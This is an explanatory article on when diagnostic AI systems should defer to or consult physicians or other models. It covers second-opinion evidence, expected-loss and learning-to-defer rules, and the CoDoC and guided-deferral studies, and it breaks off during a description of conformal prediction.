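# When diagnostic AI should consult a physician or another AI, and how consultation fails

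## What a diagnostic consultation is, and the forms it takes with machines

A diagnostic consultation is a request for another physician's or AI system's judgment on a case before anyone settles on a diagnosis. Physicians have long consulted each other. Large language models (AI systems trained on text that can converse in ordinary language) now diagnose well enough that physicians can also consult them, and the models can consult physicians or other models.

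One patient from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, whose case opens Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), can stand for the whole subject. The patient had a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that has travelled to the lungs. After some improvement the symptoms got worse, and the medical team thought the medication was failing. An AI model that went through the records pointed to something else, a history of lupus, an autoimmune disease that can inflame the heart. The model was right. It read the chart after the fact and had no part in the patient's care, but suppose the hospital had been running it on the ward that day. The case could have taken four routes:

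- The AI decides alone. It settles on heart inflammation from lupus, and staff treat the patient for that.
- The AI defers to a physician. Deferral is a system's choice to leave the decision on a case to someone else. Here the model might rate its own answer as too shaky and hand the chart back to the team.
- The AI asks other AIs. Several agents, meaning language models that each have a role and instructions within a larger system, discuss the chart and return one answer. Such a group is a machine panel.
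- A physician decides and the AI checks. The team writes down "medication failing", and the model gives a second opinion, a further judgment on a case that already has one.

If the AI decides alone, nobody is there to catch a wrong answer. Deferral would have helped this patient little at first, because the team that got the chart back had the wrong theory. Agents that run on the same model might all find the lupus or all miss it. A check helps only if the team takes it seriously.

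Whoever gives the opinion, it usually comes as a differential diagnosis, which *Bayesian reasoning in residents' preliminary diagnoses* defines as the set of potential diagnoses. Sensitivity is the share of people with a given disease whom the diagnostician correctly flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the diagnostician correctly clears. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 emergency patients, 20 have a clot in the lungs. A system with 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity flags 19 of those 20, along with 196 of the 980 who have no clot. If every flag goes to a physician, that physician sees about eleven patients for each clot the system finds. A stricter system would send the physician fewer patients without clots but would miss more clots. Lengthening a differential involves a similar trade-off, because a longer list is more likely to include the true disease but also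 includes more wrong ones.

### Advice and responsibility

The American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP) distinguishes "consultation" from "referral", which people often conflate in everyday speech. Its policy *Consultations, Referrals, and Transfers of Care* (2019, revised October 2025) defines a consultation as a request for another physician's advisory opinion, which the requesting physician weighs along with other considerations, such as the patient's preferences. A referral asks another physician to manage one or more of the patient's conditions, and whoever accepts it is accountable for the care plan. *Beyond the referral playbook* (2022), from the American College of Physicians (ACP), uses the term "cognitive consultation" for the purest form of consultation, in which a specialist answers a discrete question and does not go on to manage the problem.

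Advice can make a referral unnecessary. In *Transforming healthcare delivery*, a study of a service that gives primary care clinicians specialist advice by phone, the clinicians reported that 84% of 608 calls avoided an in-person referral. This figure is self-reported and does not measure whether the patients did as well as they would have in a specialist's office.

An AI that checks a physician's diagnosis is a consultant in this sense, and so is a machine panel that advises another system. Deferral is harder to classify. A system that reads scans might leave one difficult scan to a radiologist and carry on with the rest, which transfers the decision but not the patient. Or it might send the patient to a specialist clinic, which is a referral. A design has to specify which of these happens, because people handle the matter largely by custom, and software has no access to customs that nobody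 has written down. *Patient and Clinician Perceptions of Factors Relevant to Ideal Specialty Consultations* draws on interviews with 38 specialists, hospital physicians, patients and relatives, and identifies 11 exchanges of information in an ideal consultation, governed mostly by unwritten protocols. Some of these exchanges had no clinical content and served only to signal "whose court the ball is in".

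Under the American Medical Association's ethics opinion *Consultation, referral, second opinions*, physicians should consult only health care professionals who have the appropriate knowledge and skills and are licensed to provide the service. A language model might have the knowledge and skills, but it has no obvious way to get a licence.

### What physicians gain by asking each other

The case for consulting anyone depends on how often a second look changes the diagnosis. *Extent of diagnostic agreement among medical referrals* (Van Such et al., 2017) compared the referral and final diagnoses of 286 patients whom primary care clinicians had referred to the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota in 2009 and 2010. The two diagnoses were the same in 12% of cases. The final diagnosis refined the original in 66% and was distinctly different in 21% (62 patients).

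Mayo Clinic's announcement of the study said that "as many as 88 percent" of patients went home with a new or refined diagnosis. The 21% figure is more useful, because the 88 percent combines patients whose diagnosis was made more precise with those who received a different one. But the 21% is not an error rate for primary care, since clinicians refer the patients who puzzle them and the study counted Mayo's final diagnosis as the truth. James Naessens, who led the research, also worried about patients who are never referred, and the study has no data on them. These cases were also referrals in the sense used above, because Mayo physicians saw the patients and could order services of their own. They therefore had more information than someone who only gives advice.

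There is no general rate at which second opinions change a diagnosis, because the rate depends on which patients get one. When patients seek the second opinion themselves, the new physician confirms the diagnosis in 50% to 57% of cases and changes it in 13% to 15%, according to the systematic review *Patient-initiated second medical consultations*. *Second opinions for spinal surgery*, a scoping review, found two studies of diagnostic agreement, which reported rates of 53% and 96%. In *Outcomes of second opinions in general internal medicine*, only 15% of the 173 patients arrived with a diagnosis to confirm or change. Treatment seems to change more often than diagnosis. Among lung cancer patients in the review of patient-initiated opinions, the first and second physicians differed on the diagnosis in 9% of cases and on treatment in 37%.

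The best evidence on whether consultation reduces harm to patients, beyond changing their diagnoses, comes from a French trial, *Effect of Systematic Physician Cross-checking on Reducing Adverse Events* (2018), in which emergency physicians at six hospitals went over their cases with each other. Adverse events occurred in 54 of the 840 cross-checked patients (6.4%) and in 90 of the 840 patients under standard care (10.7%), or one fewer for every 24 patients cross-checked, according to JournalFeed's *CHARMED RCT*. Near misses fell as well. The benefit is less certain for preventable adverse events, the outcome that matters most, because the trial did not detect a significant effect on them, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Systematic crosschecking between emergency physicians may decrease adverse events*.

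Physicians can also gain from each other without talking. Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, merged the differentials that physicians and medical students had written separately for online cases into one weighted list. Merged lists from as few as two people were more accurate than individual physicians, and accuracy rose with group size up to nine. Groups of non-specialists also outperformed single specialists on cases in the specialist's own field. However, the cases were tidy and structured, and the contributors worked independently, which people tend not to do once they discuss a case.

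A physician's wish for help is a weak sign that the physician needs it. In the experiment behind *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, residents (physicians in training) wanted to consult further resources in 59% of the cases they diagnosed correctly and 68% of those they got wrong, a difference that was not statistically significant. They were also poorly calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence was a poor match for how often they were right.

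### The informal question

Hospital clinicians often ask specialists questions in a corridor or over the phone, and the specialists answer without seeing the patient. Physicians call this a "curbside" consultation. *From Hallway Chats to Best Practice* (Gwiazdon and Stead, 2026) describes the practice as ubiquitous, with no consensus on how to do it well.

*Prospective comparison of curbside versus formal consultations* (Burden and colleagues, 2013) measured what curbside consultations miss. At Denver Health, a public hospital, a hospitalist (a physician who specialises in inpatients) answered each curbside question as usual, free to ask anything but unable to open the patient's record. Later the same day, a second hospitalist, who knew only the patient's identity and the question, examined the patient, read the record and gave formal advice. The two then compared their findings for each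 of the 47 patients.

The information in the curbside question was faulty in 24 of the 47 cases: inaccurate in 13 and incomplete in 16, including five where it was both. The formal advice differed from the curbside advice in 19 of these 24 cases and in 7 of the other 23. The formal consultation changed the patient's management in 28 cases, and all ten major changes were for patients whose information had been faulty. In one case, the clinician asked when to repeat a chest X-ray, and the formal consultation found that the patient was septic with a drug-resistant infection and needed different antibiotics.

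Burden and colleagues found nothing that predicted a faulty question. Neither the seniority of the person asking nor the number of questions the hospitalist asked back made a detectable difference, though 47 patients is too few to rule out a modest effect. The hospitalists also judged their own disagreements, using the formal consultation as the standard, and only ten of the questions concerned diagnosis (most were about treatment). Still, two competent physicians with adequate information gave different advice in 7 of 23 cases, or about 30%, so some disagreement between a physician and a machine would be ordinary even if both were good.

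A language model that works from a typed summary is like a physician giving a curbside consultation. It can ask questions, but it cannot check the answers unless it has the record.

### How good the machine's own judgment is

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, April 2026) compared diagnoses by OpenAI's o1 model with those of two attending physicians (fully qualified senior doctors) in internal medicine. The model and the physicians were given the text of the records of 76 real patients from the Beth Israel Deaconess emergency room, as each record stood at three moments, and each wrote a differential of up to five diagnoses. Two other attending physicians graded the lists without knowing who or what had written them. When asked to guess the source, they mostly said they could not tell. The table shows how often a list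 contained the exact diagnosis or a very close one.

| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency physician's evaluation | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead over the better physician was nine patients at triage, when the least information is available, and two at admission. The differences were statistically significant only at the two stages before admission. OpenAI released o1 in December 2024 and has since replaced it, so the figures are more likely to understate the performance of current models than to overstate it.

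The set-up favours a reader of text and supplies some of the diagnostic reasoning. According to the study's preprint, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, the triage records included the nurse's presumptive diagnosis. Records from the later stages included the treating doctors' own reasoning, so those scores partly measure how well the model and the two physicians used that reasoning. The sample contained only patients admitted to the hospital, which leaves out everyone the emergency room sent home. The two graders had also determined each patient's true diagnosis themselves.

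Counting a diagnosis as correct if it appears anywhere on a list of five is also a generous standard. It suits a consultant, whose job is to raise possibilities, better than it suits a system that must act on one. In a separate experiment on 143 published teaching cases, Brodeur and colleagues found that o1-preview, an earlier version of the model, had the right diagnosis on its list in 78.3% of cases and ranked it first in 52%. On dangerous, "cannot-miss" diagnoses, o1-preview did not do significantly better than GPT-4, attending physicians or residents.

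Brodeur and colleagues call the emergency test a proof of concept because emergency decisions often depend more on how urgent a case is and where the patient should go next than on the name of the disease. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield, an outside expert quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, objects that the paper does not analyze where, or for whom, the model fails. This is probably the most important criticism for anyone designing a consultation, because a hospital cannot use a 67% average to identify which patients need a second reader.

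Arya Rao and colleagues at Harvard reported less favourable results in an April 2026 study, summarised in HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026). They found that models were accurate on final diagnoses but weaker at generating differentials. The best models, Grok 4 and GPT-5, scored 78% overall across five areas of clinical reasoning, according to Technology Networks' *AI remains lacking in clinical reasoning abilities*. Scoring may explain part of the conflict with Brodeur and colleagues, because a list can contain the right answer and still omit other diseases that a careful physician would want to exclude.

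Good advice must also influence the decision. For two of their experiments, Brodeur and colleagues reused scores from earlier studies in which some physicians had access to GPT-4. On questions about managing patients, the median score was 42% for GPT-4 alone, 41% for physicians with GPT-4, and 34% for physicians with conventional resources. Xing interprets the similarity between the first two scores as a possible sign of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when it is wrong. Similar medians are weak evidence for that, and the diagnostic cases suggest the opposite. GPT-4 alone scored 92% on those cases, while physicians scored 76% with access to it and 74% without.

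## Deciding whether to consult: costs, probabilities and learned deferral

Consultations take time and consultants make mistakes, so a diagnostic system needs a rule for when to ask. The usual approach is to assign a numerical loss to each kind of mistake and to the consultation itself, then compare the expected total loss with and without consulting.

### The expected-loss rule

Let p be the probability that a patient has the disease, given everything the machine has seen. The machine can flag the patient or clear them. If it clears someone who has the disease, that is a miss, and if it flags someone who does not, that is a false alarm. It picks whichever option has the lower expected cost, so on its own it faces a loss of

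min(p × cost of a miss, (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm)

Now suppose the machine asks a consultant with sensitivity s and specificity t, and adopts the answer. The consultant misses a share 1 − s of the patients who have the disease and wrongly flags a share 1 − t of those who do not. The expected loss becomes

p(1 − s) × cost of a miss + (1 − p)(1 − t) × cost of a false alarm + cost of asking

The machine should consult when this second loss is smaller.

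Suppose a miss carries a loss of 100, a false alarm 5 and a consultation 1, and the consultant has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The units are arbitrary because only the ratios matter. Let p be the probability that the patient has the disease. Without a consultation, the machine clears patients up to p = 4.8% and flags everyone above that. Consulting has an expected loss of 1.5 + 9.5p. Clearing the patient has an expected loss of 100p, so consulting is better than clearing once p exceeds 1.7%. Flagging the patient has an expected loss of 5(1 − p), so consulting is better than flagging until p reaches 24%. Consulting therefore has the lowest expected loss when p is between 1.7% and 24%.

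The consultant's 90% sensitivity is an average, but the decision to consult depends on its sensitivity for cases like this one. Suppose the disease presents in an unusual way that the consultant also tends to overlook, and sensitivity on such cases falls to 60%. The range of disease probabilities in which consulting is worthwhile then narrows to between 2.5% and 7.9%. The table gives the expected loss per patient at several probabilities.

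| Probability of disease | Machine alone | Consultant with 90% sensitivity | Consultant with 60% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.00 | 1.60 | 1.90 |
| 2% | 2.00 | 1.69 | 2.29 |
| 5% | 4.75 | 1.98 | 3.48 |
| 20% | 4.00 | 3.40 | 9.40 |
| 50% | 2.50 | 6.25 | 21.25 |

When the probability of disease is 50%, the machine is as uncertain as it can be, but it still should not consult. Without consulting, it would flag all of 100 such patients and raise 50 false alarms, for a loss of 250. The better consultant would prevent 45 of those false alarms, reducing the loss by 225, but would also clear five patients who have the disease, adding 500. Uncertainty alone is therefore not a sufficient reason to consult, because the consultant must also be good enough on these particular cases to improve on what the machine would do anyway.

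The range is the same whether the machine adopts the consultant's answer or weighs it against its own estimate. If a "no" from the consultant would still leave the risk high enough to flag the patient, the consultation cannot affect the decision and has no benefit. If the answer would change the decision, weighing it and adopting it lead to the same decision.

In the example, consulting the better consultant reduces the expected loss by at most 3.8, which happens when clearing and flagging have equal expected losses. If the consultation itself adds more loss than that, it is never worthwhile. For the consultant with the blind spot, the maximum reduction is 2.4. In a hospital, the loss from consulting includes the delay to the patient and the physician's time, so it probably rises as the queue of deferred cases gets longer.

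All of this assumes p is roughly right. A machine that estimates the risk at 1% when it is actually 10% will clear the patient without consulting anyone. Getting a trustworthy probability from a language model is a separate problem.

### Chow's rule

The classical rule for declining to answer comes from C. Chow's 1970 work on the trade-off between errors and rejections in recognition systems. Declining has a fixed cost c, measured as a fraction of the cost of an error, and the system answers only if its confidence is at least 1 − c. If declining has a tenth of the cost of an error, the system needs at least 90% confidence to answer.

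The expected-loss rule reduces to Chow's rule when the consultant is never wrong. With s = t = 1, the loss from consulting is the cost of asking, and in the example above consulting is worthwhile at any probability between 1% and 80%, so a 50% case is well worth asking about. The same simplification works for a fallible consultant whose expected loss is the same on every case, because that loss can be added to the fixed cost. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) prove this equivalence in *Predict Responsibly*. Physicians' expected loss varies, however, because they find some cases much harder than others, and those may or may not be the cases that are hard for the machine.

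Even where the fixed cost is reasonable, the machine must be more accurate on the cases where it is more confident. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) shows that raising the confidence threshold steadily improves a system's accuracy on the cases it keeps if and only if no band of lower-confidence cases is more accurate than the cases above it. This condition nearly restates the conclusion, but a hospital can check it on old cases before relying on a threshold. In Doku's experiments, thresholds worked well when uncertainty came from sparse data, including on hospital triage records. They worked badly on film ratings after viewers' tastes had changed, because the system's confidence was based on how many ratings it had seen, and the old ratings were now misleading. Similar trouble seems likely in a hospital that has changed its scanners or its mix of patients, though Doku's evidence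 for this failure is not medical.

### Learning to defer

Learning to defer replaces the fixed cost with an estimate of how well the physician would do on each case. Madras and colleagues give the example of a melanoma detector that performs poorly on non-pigmented melanoma. Under Chow's rule, it would pass these cases to a physician. But if the physician is even worse at them, the model should answer despite its low confidence. It should also pass on more cases than its uncertainty alone would suggest wherever the physician is especially good.

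In a set-up tested by Madras and colleagues, a model either predicts or passes the case to a decision-maker, who may have extra information and gives the final answer. Training reduces the errors of the whole arrangement, so the model's own accuracy on cases it passes no longer matters. Madras and colleagues had no records of real decision-makers, so they trained a second classifier on additional information as a stand-in. They made it less reliable for one subgroup in each dataset by flipping 30% of its answers for men in a set of health insurance records and for younger people in a set of criminal defendants. The model learned to pass fewer cases from these subgroups and more from the others. On the criminal data, the best combinations were more accurate than either the model or the stand-in alone, even though the stand-in was less accurate than the model overall.

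In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) show that if all errors are equally bad and asking carries no penalty, the ideal rule is for the machine to defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the machine's best answer. If asking does carry a penalty, the expert's advantage has to exceed it. This is the expected-loss rule again, with the losses for a miss and a false alarm both set to 1.

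They also found a fairly simple way to train a system to follow the rule. The classifier gets a "defer" output alongside its outputs for the possible diagnoses. On each case, training rewards the classifier for putting weight on the true diagnosis and, if the expert got that case right, on "defer" too. Mozannar and Sontag prove that with enough data and a flexible enough model, the weight on each diagnosis becomes proportional to its probability, and the weight on "defer" becomes proportional to the expert's chance of being right. Suppose the machine's best diagnosis has a 70% probability and the expert is right 80% of the time on such cases. The weights are then 0.39 for the diagnosis and 0.44 for "defer", so the case goes to the expert.

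A more obvious method is to train the classifier separately, train a second model to predict when the expert is right, and send each case to whichever is predicted to be more reliable. This also gives the right rule in theory, but it can fail when the classifier has limited capacity. Mozannar and Sontag give an example with two groups of patients, in which the expert is perfect on the larger group and the classifier is linear. A classifier trained alone is fitted to both groups and fits neither. If it is trained together with the deferral rule, it can classify the smaller group correctly, because the expert will handle the larger one.

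This matters less for a hospital, because hospitals usually buy their diagnostic AI and cannot retrain it. The method also needs many cases with a record of both the expert's answer and the correct answer. Mozannar and Sontag tested it on chest X-rays, but with synthetic experts.

### Predicting where physicians will disagree

The true diagnosis is often the hardest thing to obtain, since it may take a biopsy or years of follow-up. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2018), in *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, tried to train a model without it. The model predicts from a photograph of the retina how much physicians would disagree about its grade, so that contested cases can go to a second physician. Physicians grade these photographs from 1 to 5 for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness, and a grade of 3 or above means that the patient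 needs a specialist promptly. On more than 20% of the images, the physicians disagreed about whether the grade was at least 3.

One measure of disagreement is the probability that two grades drawn at random for the same image differ. A model can predict this probability directly, or it can predict the distribution of grades and compute the disagreement from that. The second approach is systematically biased because the physicians saw information that the model did not. Suppose two patients have identical photographs, but their histories lead every physician to grade one as mild and the other as severe. A model that predicts grades from the photograph will give mild and severe equal probability, which looks like maximal disagreement, although the physicians agreed about each patient. A model trained to predict disagreement directly would learn to predict none.

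The direct method did modestly better in practice. Raghu and colleagues report an area under the curve of 78.1% for the direct method and 76.6% for the best version of the indirect one. This measure is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen contested image above a randomly chosen uncontested one. For a smaller set of images, three physicians had discussed their grades and reached a consensus. On this set the models had to predict whether the majority of the individual grades differed from the consensus, and the best direct model scored 81.0%, against 79.0% for the indirect method. Raghu and colleagues also ranked these images by how far individual grades strayed from the consensus. The direct models' rankings matched this ranking about as well as one based on five physicians' grades did.

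The test against the consensus is the important one, because disagreement alone is an imperfect guide to who needs a second opinion. If every physician makes the same mistake on an image, there is no disagreement to predict. Where physicians disagree a lot, confidence in the first opinion falls, but a single extra physician is also less reliable, so s and t in the expected-loss rule fall too. Such a case may need several physicians or a specialist. A score that predicts disagreement is probably best used to order a queue for review, which is one of the uses Raghu and colleagues tested.

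### CoDoC

CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral-to-Clinical Workflow) is a deferral system from Google and DeepMind for diagnostic AIs that cannot be retrained. The preprint *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes the system, and *Nature Medicine* published the final version of the paper in July 2023.

1. The hospital runs its diagnostic AI on a set of past cases. For each image the AI gives a confidence score between 0 (certainly no disease) and 1 (certainly disease).
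2. For each case the hospital also looks up what the clinician concluded and what turned out to be true. CoDoC needs only these three items per case and never sees the images.
3. CoDoC estimates how reliable the AI and the clinicians were at each level of the score. A setting between 0 and 1 fixes how much sensitivity counts against specificity, much as the costs of a miss and a false alarm do in the expected-loss rule.
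4. From these estimates it computes the advantage of deferring at each score, and marks the stretches of the scale where the advantage is positive.
5. When a new image arrives, CoDoC checks where its score falls. If it falls in a marked stretch, the case goes to clinicians. Otherwise the AI's answer stands and no clinician reads the image.

Step 3 includes some smoothing, so each estimate also uses cases with similar scores. Without it, many cut-offs fit a small set of past cases equally well, and some will do badly on new patients. Dvijotham and colleagues found that smoothing helped with a small set and made almost no difference with large ones.

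The largest test used mammograms from 25,856 women at two English screening centres between 2012 and 2015, of whom 414 had a biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. In Britain two readers look at each mammogram, and a third may settle a disagreement. CoDoC could defer either to one reader or to this whole process. The table shows the results when Dvijotham and colleagues tuned CoDoC for specificity.

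| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity | Human reads per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 62.7% | 92.8% | 1 |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| CoDoC, deferring to one reader | 64.4% | 96.5% | 0.15 |
| CoDoC, deferring to double reading | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |

The main result, in the last row, is slightly better accuracy than double reading with a third of the work. DeepMind's *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* and the preprint's abstract both report a 25% fall in false positives. The specificities in the preprint imply a smaller fall of about a fifth, from 3.9% to 3.1% of the women without cancer. When tuned for sensitivity instead, the same arrangement found 71.0% of cancers at a specificity of 95.1%.

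Dvijotham and colleagues describe the version that defers to one reader as more accurate than double reading, at 15% of one reader's workload. Its specificity was higher, but its sensitivity was 3.2 points lower, so it missed about 13 more of the 414 cancers. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a missed cancer does compared with a false alarm, and on how much a radiologist's time is worth. In their statistical tests, they also counted a loss of up to five percentage points as "non-inferior", which is a wide margin for cancer detection.

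CoDoC also did well with a different company's AI on 7,074 examinations from New York, matching the radiologists' sensitivity of 96.7% and raising specificity from 84.5% to 90.9% with about half the reading. But the test set included only about 30 cancers, so one more missed cancer would have lowered sensitivity by over three points. In another American population, on which the diagnostic AI had not been trained, the AI alone did slightly worse than the radiologists, but CoDoC, tuned on local cases, did better than both.

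The tuberculosis results show that a consultant who is less accurate overall can still be worth asking, as long as the system asks about the right cases. Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on chest X-rays from 23,954 people screened in Dhaka, Bangladesh, with five commercial AI systems that select people for a sputum test. All five were more accurate than the radiologists. For three of them, sending roughly one case in three or four to a radiologist still raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 points.

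CoDoC gave no significant improvement for the two best systems. To test whether a better deferral rule could have helped, Dvijotham and colleagues trained CoDoC directly on the test cases and let it use up to ten separate ranges of the score. Even then, it gained almost nothing. No rule based on the score could have picked out the cases where the radiologists were right and the AI was wrong. This check needs only past cases, so it is useful for a hospital to run before buying a deferral system.

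A single score gives little information for deciding whether to trust the AI or the physician. CoDoC handles two patients with the same score the same way, even if a physician would find one easy to diagnose and the other hard. Sometimes the score is still enough. In the British data, the AI raised too many false alarms in women over 70, and CoDoC deferred more of these women without knowing their ages. This recovered much of the lost specificity, though CoDoC's specificity in this group was still lower than the human reader's.

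The more serious limitation is that every result is a simulation on old records. When CoDoC "deferred" a mammogram, the researchers looked up what a reader had concluded years earlier, when the image was one of many in an ordinary workload. A reader working with CoDoC would see mainly the cases the AI had deferred, and would know why. That could make the reader more careful or more inclined to suspect cancer, and either would change s and t. The historical readers also worked without AI, whereas many clinicians now use it as an aid. Dvijotham and colleagues acknowledge that measuring the real gains would take prospective studies, and DeepMind's announcement likewise calls the settings "hypothetical".

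### Deferring with the machine's reading attached

In all of these systems, either the AI or the physician decides each case alone. Banerjee, Sayin and colleagues (2025), in *MedGellan*, call this a separation of responsibilities and consider it wasteful. The AI has already read the scan when it defers, so it could pass its reading on to the physician. Their experiment cannot show whether this helps physicians, because it used language models in place of physicians.

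In theory, choosing both a consultant and the information to provide is a small extension of the expected-loss rule. Each combination has its own error rate and cost, and the system should pick the one with the lowest expected loss once that cost is included. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) works out the general case. For a given consultant, extra information is worth providing only if it reduces the expected loss by more than it costs. A consultant who is weaker without the extra information can become the best choice if the information helps that consultant enough.

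Montreuil and colleagues show that a natural way to train such a system, which multiplies a score for the choice of consultant by a score for the choice of information, can make it pick the wrong consultant. In their example, one expert has an expected cost of 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, while another has an expected cost of 0.20 either way. The best option is the first expert without advice, but the high expected cost with advice lowers that expert's score, so the system picks the other one. Their experiments used no medical data.

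Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, tested the idea with real radiologists' readings. Their main dataset, Collab-CXR, has 324 chest X-rays read by up to ten radiologists, both with and without an AI's output. Sun and colleagues trained a router to choose, for each possible finding, among the AI's answer, an unaided radiologist and a radiologist who had seen the AI's output. They averaged the results over 20 random splits of the data.

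| Who decides | Accuracy on Collab-CXR |
|---|---|
| Unaided radiologists | 91.9% |
| AI alone | 92.0% |
| Radiologists shown the AI's reading | 92.3% |
| Ordinary deferral (AI or unaided radiologist) | 92.0% |
| Deferral with guidance (all three options) | 97.5% |

Ordinary deferral did not improve accuracy, while the extra option raised it by more than five points and sent 38.2% of cases to a radiologist. On its face, this strongly supports giving physicians the machine's reading in selected cases, especially since showing it to them in every case barely helped.

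One reason to be careful with this result is that the router seems to have learned very little about individual patients. It reached the same 97.5% accuracy when given only the name of the finding, such as "fracture" or "cardiomegaly" (an enlarged heart). A router with only that input has to treat every X-ray alike, so it amounts to a fixed list of who should look for each finding. Adding the image features to the simple neural network's input lowered its accuracy to between 93.1% and 94.4%. A fixed list could still be useful and would be easy to audit, but it does not identify the patients whose X-rays the AI will misread.

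The result for ordinary deferral is also suspiciously poor. The AI and the unaided radiologists were almost equally accurate overall, but the AI was well ahead on fractures, cardiomegaly and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). The radiologists must have been better on other findings, so simply assigning each finding to whichever was better at it should have beaten both. Sun and colleagues suspect that the router overfitted, meaning that it learned quirks of a small dataset. If so, part of the gap between 92.0% and 97.5% comes from the router's poor training rather than from the guidance.

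The "radiologist" in these results is a composite. Different radiologists had read different images, so Sun and colleagues pooled their judgments to get enough data. Pooling hides the strengths and weaknesses of individuals, which are a large part of what a deferral system is supposed to use. Pooled judgments also tend to be better than individual ones, as Barnett and colleagues found with physicians' differentials, whereas a hospital that defers a case at night gets only one radiologist's judgment.

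The accuracy figure is also per label. Each X-ray has 14 possible findings, and each correct "absent" counts as much as a correct "present". If the errors were independent, a reader who is right on 97.5% of labels would get all 14 right on about 70% of X-rays, compared with 31% for a reader who is right on 92%, so the improvement would still be large. But the measure gives a missed collapsed lung the same weight as a false alarm, which the expected-loss rule is meant to avoid. And because the router decides finding by finding, the 38.2% probably refers to findings and not to X-rays. If a third of X-rays had no deferred findings, radiologists would still have to open the other two thirds.

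Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment on two larger datasets, and guidance again did better than ordinary deferral, scoring 98.8% against 95.0% on CheXpert and 96.9% against 95.3% on VinDr-CXR. Ordinary deferral did beat the baselines on these datasets, which supports the suspicion that something went wrong with it on Collab-CXR. However, neither dataset includes readings by radiologists who had seen an AI's output. Sun and colleagues simulated those readings, and the AI's own answers, by randomly flipping correct labels with a set probability for each finding, chosen to resemble the pattern in Collab-CXR. The simulated data therefore already contain much of what the replications would need to confirm. The evidence that guidance helps real radiologists on selected cases still comes from the 324 X-rays.

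## How language models judge that a case is beyond them

The expected-loss rule needs a probability of disease. The imaging AIs that CoDoC works with give one number per scan, but a language model talking to a patient produces sentences. It may also have to stop for reasons unrelated to its confidence in a diagnosis. Three situations call for different actions:

- Information is missing, and the patient or the record could supply it. The model should ask. A man with type 1 diabetes who reports thirst and nausea may be able to measure his blood sugar within a minute, and a consultant would want that number too.
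- The case is hard. The model has all the facts it can get and still cannot tell which disease they point to. It should consult someone or defer, provided the consultant is better on such cases.
- The case is urgent. The model should send the patient to emergency care, whether or not it knows the diagnosis.

A low confidence score can result from missing information or a hard case, and the score alone does not show which. Urgency may not affect the score. A model can be 99% sure that a patient is having a severe asthma attack, and that patient needs a physician sooner than someone with a puzzling but harmless rash. The system should therefore check for urgency first, separately from confidence.

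### Substitutes for a probability

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. *OmniMed-Jev* (Tang and Chen, 2026) points out that this is the probability of a string of text, not of the diagnosis. Suppose a model would write "pulmonary embolism" 40% of the time, "PE" 25% of the time and "a clot in the lung" 10% of the time. The model names the same disease in 75% of its answers, but no single wording has a probability above 40%. Even the 75% is only how often the model names the disease, which may not match how often it is right.

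Outsiders often cannot see a model's token probabilities. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) left OpenAI's reasoning models out of one comparison because OpenAI does not release their probabilities.

The easiest substitute is to ask the model how sure it is. Tang and Chen conclude from their review of the medical literature that neither stated confidence nor token probabilities reveal much about whether an answer is right. They attribute this to the later stages of training, which make models more accurate but inflate their confidence.

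Another option is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. This works with any model, but a model can give the same wrong answer each time. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) proposes a rule for when to abstain on medical answers that models agree on.

A developer can also train a separate estimator, on cases with known answers, to predict whether the model is right. Tang and Chen instead changed the diagnostic model itself, so that it takes a medical image and a list of candidate answers and returns a probability for each candidate. They compared it with a model that had the same underlying network and training images but wrote its answers as text. The gap between reported probabilities and observed accuracy was 9 to 126 times smaller for the new model in three of four types of task, while accuracy was similar. The new model also received more detailed training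 signals, so the output format may not explain all of the improvement. The method also requires a list of candidate answers, which a patient who starts a chat with a vague complaint does not provide.

A fixed list of danger signs lets a system refer patients without estimating a probability. The list's writers decide in advance that chest pain with breathlessness, for example, means a trip to the emergency department, and the system applies that rule whatever the model's most likely diagnosis is. A hospital can read the list and test each entry, but it covers only the signs its writers thought of, and the software still has to recognise them in the patient's own words.

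### Abstaining when information is missing

Machcha and colleagues built the MedAbstain benchmark to test whether models decline to answer when essential facts are missing. It uses multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams and AMBOSS, a private question bank. Each question has four versions: the original, one with an added option to abstain, one with some key details removed, and one with both changes. They used GPT-4.1-mini to select the details to remove.

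Machcha and colleagues measured uncertainty with conformal prediction, which turns a model's probabilities into a set of plausible answers. In its simpler form, it works as follows:

1. Set aside 30% of the questions and record the probability that the model gave to the correct option on each.
2. Choose a cutoff that about 90% of these probabilities reach.
3. On a new question, keep every option whose probability reaches the cutoff.

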